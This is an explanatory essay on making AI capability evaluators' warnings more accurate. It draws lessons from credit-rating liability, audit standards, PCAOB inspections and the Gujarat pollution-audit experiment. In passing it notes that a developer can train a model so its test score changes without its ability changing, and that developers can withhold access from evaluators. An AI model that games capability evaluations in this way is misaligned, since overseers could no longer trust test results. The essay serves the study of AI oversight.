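Misses are easier to count than false alarms. If someone later gets the same model, with the same tools, to do what the evaluator said it could not do, the evaluator missed a capability. A false alarm is almost impossible to prove, because a better test could always reveal the capability.

One solution is to ask a narrower question, such as whether a skilled team using the unrestricted model could complete a given task within three months. If the team fails, the warning counts as a false alarm for that amount of effort only.

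OpenAI published 95% confidence intervals for many of ChatGPT agent's test scores. The intervals estimate how much a score might vary if the model attempted the same questions again. OpenAI notes that they can be too narrow for small tests because they don't fully allow for differences between questions. Even perfect intervals would not show how often the company puts a model in the wrong category.

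Three declarations are too few to judge how accurate such warnings are. Even if later tests had confirmed all three, that would be weak evidence of skill, because a developer whose warnings were right only 40% of the time would get three in a row right about once in sixteen tries. A list of warnings also leaves out any dangerous capabilities that developers failed to flag.

Evaluators would be easier to score if they gave probabilities, because "cannot rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance. In the 100-model illustration, an evaluator that gave each flagged model a 30% chance of being dangerous and each of the others a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often the capability was present.

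To check the 5%, someone would have to retest models that the evaluator had not flagged, and a small sample could easily mislead them. If testers picked 20 of the 80 unflagged models at random, they would find one of the 4 dangerous ones on average, but they would have a 31% chance of finding none and concluding that the evaluator had missed nothing. The new tests would also have to be better than the old ones, or they would probably miss the same models again.

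## Changes to rules and incentives that could improve warnings

Governments have tried many reforms to improve warnings from auditors and other paid examiners. Some only move the threshold for giving a warning, which reduces either false alarms or missed problems but increases the other. To reduce both, a reform has to give examiners better evidence or reward accuracy instead of caution.

### Raising liability

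Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower normally pays for the grade. Many people blamed the agencies' generous ratings for the financial crisis of 2008. Before Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, investors suing an agency had to prove that it knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate. The act let them sue an agency that knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation, and it let the SEC suspend an agency's registration for a whole class of securities. This made it riskier for an agency to rate a bond too highly but no riskier to raise a false alarm, because nobody is likely to sue over a low rating for a company that stays solvent.

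Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, examined 26,625 rating announcements for the bonds of American non-financial companies between 2006 and 2012. They counted a rating of BB+ or lower, which marks a bond as speculative, as a false warning if the bond did not default within a year. After allowing for market conditions and the companies' finances, they found that the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high after the act as before it, which adds about 14 percentage points to the probability for an average bond. The unadjusted share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%, but the economy was recovering.

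The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Few speculative bonds default within a year, so nearly every speculative rating counts as a false warning, and the odds of the two should rise by similar amounts. But a different model in the same paper estimates that the odds of a speculative rating rose by a factor of only 1.19. The study also can't show whether the agencies' extra caution prevented any misses, because no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating.

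Investors seem to have noticed the change. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the act and 0.65% after it, while reactions to upgrades stayed the same. False warnings also rose most in industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced little competition from Fitch and so had the most valuable reputations to protect, a difference that a recovering economy doesn't easily explain.

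Some evidence suggests that the agencies also became more careful. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) reports that after the act they waited for more quarters of good financial results before upgrading a company. They may have become more diligent, as Congress hoped, or may only have wanted to avoid being proved wrong.

A law that made AI evaluators liable for missed capabilities would be just as one-sided. Evaluators could protect themselves by writing that they "cannot rule out" almost anything, and readers would learn to ignore these warnings.

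AI evaluators could also withdraw if they faced more liability. When Dodd-Frank exposed rating agencies to claims under Section 11 of the Securities Act, the agencies refused to be named in offering documents. The market for bonds backed by pools of loans froze, and the SEC suspended the change for those bonds. An AI evaluator could likewise refuse to let a developer cite its report, which would leave investors with less information.

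### Fixed triggers

A fixed trigger takes part of the decision away from the examiner. The Belgian audit standard of 2000, which set two financial and legal criteria, led to fewer misses and more false alarms. According to *Rules Rather than Discretion in Audit Standards*, the fall in misses came particularly from auditors outside the biggest firms. A small firm that fears losing a client may find it useful to say that the rules leave it no choice, an excuse that lowers the cost of warning in the threshold formula.

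The excuse wasn't entirely true, because auditors did not have to follow the criteria and gave no warning about 37% of the companies that failed both (Vandenhaute, Breesch and Kinnart, 2024, *The International Standards on Auditing and the Accuracy of Auditors’ Going Concern*).

Belgium later replaced its standard with an international one, ISA 570, which relies more on the auditor's judgement. Vandenhaute and colleagues studied 30,339 yearly observations of distressed private companies from 2012 to 2016, on both sides of the change. False alarms fell by an estimated 8%, while misses stayed about the same. The raw figures differ by type of firm:

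| | Under the Belgian standard | Under ISA 570 |
|---|---|---|
| Four biggest firms: survivors warned | 34% | 18% |
| Four biggest firms: failures missed | 65% | 72% |
| Other firms: survivors warned | 31% | 23% |
| Other firms: failures missed | 58% | 50% |

The biggest firms seem to have raised their threshold, while the others made fewer errors of both kinds. The drop in misses at the other firms may be luck, since it rests on only 187 bankruptcies. Still, introducing the fixed criteria had reduced misses, and dropping them did not reverse that, perhaps because auditors had got used to looking for the same signs.

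For AI models, a fixed trigger would be a test score, agreed in advance, above which the evaluator must warn. A developer could hardly blame the evaluator for applying it, and outsiders could check that it had been applied. The main objection is that triggers for AI go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues give the example of early AI rules that judged how powerful a model was by the amount of computing used in its first stage of training. Developers then began to get more of their improvements from later training and from letting models compute for longer before answering, which the measure didn't capture. A developer can also train a model in ways that change its score without changing the underlying ability.

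A softer trigger might avoid some of this. If a model scored above the agreed level, the evaluator would have to either issue a warning or explain in print why the result didn't justify one. The evaluator could then still overrule a bad test.

### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects large American audit firms every year and those with fewer than 100 listed clients at least every three years. *Are PCAOB-Identified Audit Deficiencies Associated with a Change in Reporting Decisions* (2011) studied the smaller firms. Those whose inspections found deficiencies were generally more likely to warn distressed clients afterwards than before. Firms with clean inspections showed only limited signs of change, which suggests that the criticism itself had an effect. But the comparison only measures how often firms issued warnings, and more warnings can mean more false alarms.

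In principle, inspections should improve accuracy more than lawsuits do, because inspectors can hold auditors accountable for poor work rather than bad luck. An inspector can criticise a careless audit even if the client survived, and approve a careful one even if the client failed.

That depends on an inspector willing to criticise. The PCAOB inspected audits by the four biggest firms and found serious deficiencies in 26% of them in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. In *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, Bramwell (2026) reports the regulator's own view that audits improved across a broad range of firms in 2025.

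CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests another explanation, that the PCAOB's board may have removed findings its staff had proposed, but admits that this is speculation. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Audit firms see a draft of each inspection report and can ask the board to change it, and the law keeps those discussions secret. Outsiders can't tell whether the figures reflect better audits, weaker inspection or some of both.

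The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

Britain has dropped audit reforms that its governments had promised since Carillion collapsed in 2018. In January 2026 the government said they would cost companies too much, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026). Investor and business groups replied that dropping them made further collapses without adequate warning more likely. The dispute is hard to settle because companies can add up the cost of a reform, but nobody can list the losses that better warnings would have prevented. AI developers could also object that audits would cost them too much.

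Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Its inspectors would need to understand the tests, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced AI. Many inspectors would therefore have to judge former colleagues. They would also need to see the evidence that developers redact, which Anthropic has so far declined to show Parliament.

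Funding is another difficulty. The American audit regulator's budget for 2027 is $350m (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), about five times what METR raised in its recent six-month funding drive. An inspector of AI evaluators would also need funding, though it would have far fewer organisations to visit.

### Protection from dismissal

Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal found in 2003 that American companies whose audit committees were more independent were less likely to dismiss an auditor who had just given a first going-concern warning. Dismissal was also less likely when committee members owned fewer shares in the company. The committees may not fully explain these differences, since companies that appoint independent directors may also have managers who tolerate criticism.

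A fixed term can also protect an auditor, though the Belgian evidence on three-year terms suggests that the protection fades in the final year.

For an AI evaluator, this kind of protection can do more than liability. The evaluator in the earlier example never warns because it loses as much from any warning as from a miss. Doubling the loss from a miss lowers its threshold for warning to 50%. Cutting the loss from a warning by three-quarters instead lowers the threshold to 25%, without making the evaluator afraid to stay silent. An evaluator with little to lose either way can more easily write what it believes.

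A developer could offer an evaluator a contract that lasts several years and covers models not yet built. Only a board committee, or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, could end the contract early. Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and evaluators, and standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

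A developer can punish an evaluator without dismissing it, by answering questions slowly or hiding the interesting experiments. A contract can require access to "all relevant information", but the developer usually knows what is relevant before the evaluator does.

Organisations that give warnings are also protected if they don't depend on the developer. In a post on outside risk assessment, Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that being shut out by developers would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence. Such an organisation can speak freely, though it may have less inside information.

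### Who chooses and pays the examiner

The best evidence on changing who hires the examiner comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants likely to pollute heavily to hire private auditors, who measure emissions in three seasons each year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, randomly assigning about half to a new system and leaving the rest under the old one.

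In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about $480 on average. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements without notice, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors based on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements, from $700 per audit for the least accurate quarter to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

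The researchers also had a sample of the old-system plants measured again, and compared the results:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit in repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors who charged the usual, lower price probably did not take all the measurements.

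Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the experiment. Readings under the new system were much closer to the truth but still somewhat too low on average, which shows that auditors weren't protecting themselves by exaggerating. At the rating agencies, by contrast, the threat of punishment for one kind of error produced more of the other.

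The plants responded too, cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings, so a plant far above the limit had reason to cut its emissions even if it stayed over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments mattered, but they began at the same time for every plant in the new system. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency even when somebody checks the readings.

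A neutral body could assign evaluators to AI developers, pay the evaluators from a common fund and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The second team could catch dishonesty, and also tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities. The Naptime researchers, for example, got much better performance from GPT-4 Turbo than the original testers had. The developer would have to keep a copy of the model and its tools exactly as the first team tested them.

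Random assignment would mean little at first, because evaluators specialise and only one or two organisations may be able to test for biological weapons knowledge. Gujarat's regulator had power over the plants, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. But no neutral body can yet make an AI developer accept an evaluator it doesn't want. The old audits in Gujarat were also so bad that they had a lot of room to improve. Nothing suggests that AI evaluators invent their results, so the same reform would probably improve their reports by less.

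Brundage and colleagues list other ways to pay evaluators. Insurers or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could hire them, a regulator could run a funding pool, or the industry could pay a levy. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. But they do not recommend a specific model, and they say evidence on the alternatives is limited.

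An insurer has reason to care about losses up to its policy limit, but much less about a catastrophe many times larger. Having someone other than the developer pay for evaluations would also do little for METR, which takes no fees from developers but still needs their permission to see unreleased models. For an evaluator in that position, who assigns access matters more than who pays.

### Making the developer speak first

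Since the end of 2016, American accounting rules have required managers to assess whether their company can stay in business and to disclose any substantial doubt. Before that, auditors had the duty to evaluate it. If managers have already admitted the doubt, the auditor's warning adds little to the client's trouble and does the auditor less harm. But if managers deny it, an auditor who warns has to contradict them in public.

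The new rule's results so far are unimpressive. Sears's auditor gave no warning even after the company's managers had, and in nearly half of the biggest American bankruptcies of 2023, neither managers nor auditors gave one. Nobody knows how many of those companies would have received a warning under the old rules. The new rule's stricter definition of substantial doubt may have discouraged some warnings.

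AI developers are already the first to judge whether their own models have crossed a threshold, but they often don't make a claim precise enough for an outsider to contradict. METR could object to Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" because Anthropic had given a number. Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders mostly assess developers' models instead of verifying developers' claims, partly because the claims are too vague to verify.

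A useful rule would require the developer to state, before the evaluator reports, how likely it thinks its model is to have each dangerous capability and what test result would change that estimate. The objection is that lawyers would soon write these statements, and a developer that feared being wrong would give a range too wide for any result to contradict.

### Changing what the report says

Auditors who see no material uncertainty have often been able to say little about going concern. *ISA 570 (Revised 2024)*, the new version of the international standard, will require every audit report to include a section on going concern. Auditors who give no warning will have to state that they have not identified a material uncertainty. The standard applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Auditors of companies listed in the US follow the PCAOB's rules instead.

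A signed statement is easier to hold against an auditor than silence, so the revised standard will probably make missed warnings more damaging to auditors. It may also make them consider whether the company can stay in business before they sign. But because most companies are sound, readers will see nearly the same paragraph in every report and may stop reading it.

Auditors could also give graded opinions. Many audit reports outside the US already have a section for "key audit matters", the issues that needed most of the auditor's attention. An auditor can use it to describe a company that came close to a going-concern warning. Harding (2024), in *Comments of the AFAANZ Auditing and Assurance Standards Committee*, asked for clearer guidance on when going-concern problems belong there. A middle category makes it easier for a nervous auditor to report a doubt, but also to avoid giving the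 full warning.

Adding more grades to a warning doesn't remove the pressure on the person who assigns them. Rating agencies had 22 grades to choose from, and after Dodd-Frank they seem to have lowered companies' ratings to protect themselves.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how far readers can rely on an AI audit, separately from what the audit found. At the lowest level, which they describe as the best of current practice, the evaluator relies heavily on what the developer provides. At the next level, the evaluator needs more confidential information and must examine the whole company. At the highest level, the evaluator could rule out any significant deception by the developer, but the top two levels are not yet technically feasible.

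This would help readers distinguish a finding of "no dangerous capability" after five days of restricted testing from the same finding after months inside the company. But people might mistake the level of assurance for a safety grade, even though an evaluator can be very sure that a model is dangerous.

### Marking a developer down for withheld access

Evaluators also have to decide what to write about a developer that won't give them access. Buck describes this as a choice between good incentives and calibration. If evaluators give their best guess, a developer with something bad to hide does better by hiding it. If they assume the worst, developers have a reason to cooperate, but the published risk estimate no longer reflects what the evaluators believe.

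Suppose two developers refuse access. One is hiding evidence that its model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous capability. The other wants to protect trade secrets, and its model has a 4% chance. An evaluator that can't tell them apart would rate both at the average, 17%, so refusing helps the first developer and hurts the second. To make refusal unattractive to the first, the evaluator would have to rate both above 30%, nearly twice the true average.

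Assuming the worst about what a company hasn't disclosed can also damage the evaluator's credibility. AI Lab Watch, a project that scores developers on safety, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind, who were best placed to know whether the mark was fair, said it made the scores less credible, according to Buck.

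Auditors have a partial answer to this problem. If a client withholds important evidence, the auditor can decline to give an opinion without claiming to have found something wrong. An AI evaluator could similarly report "not assessed", list what the developer refused and give its best estimate separately. The estimate would stay honest, and regulators or customers could decide how to treat the refusal. But if no regulator or customer insisted on an assessment, the developer could refuse and lose very little.
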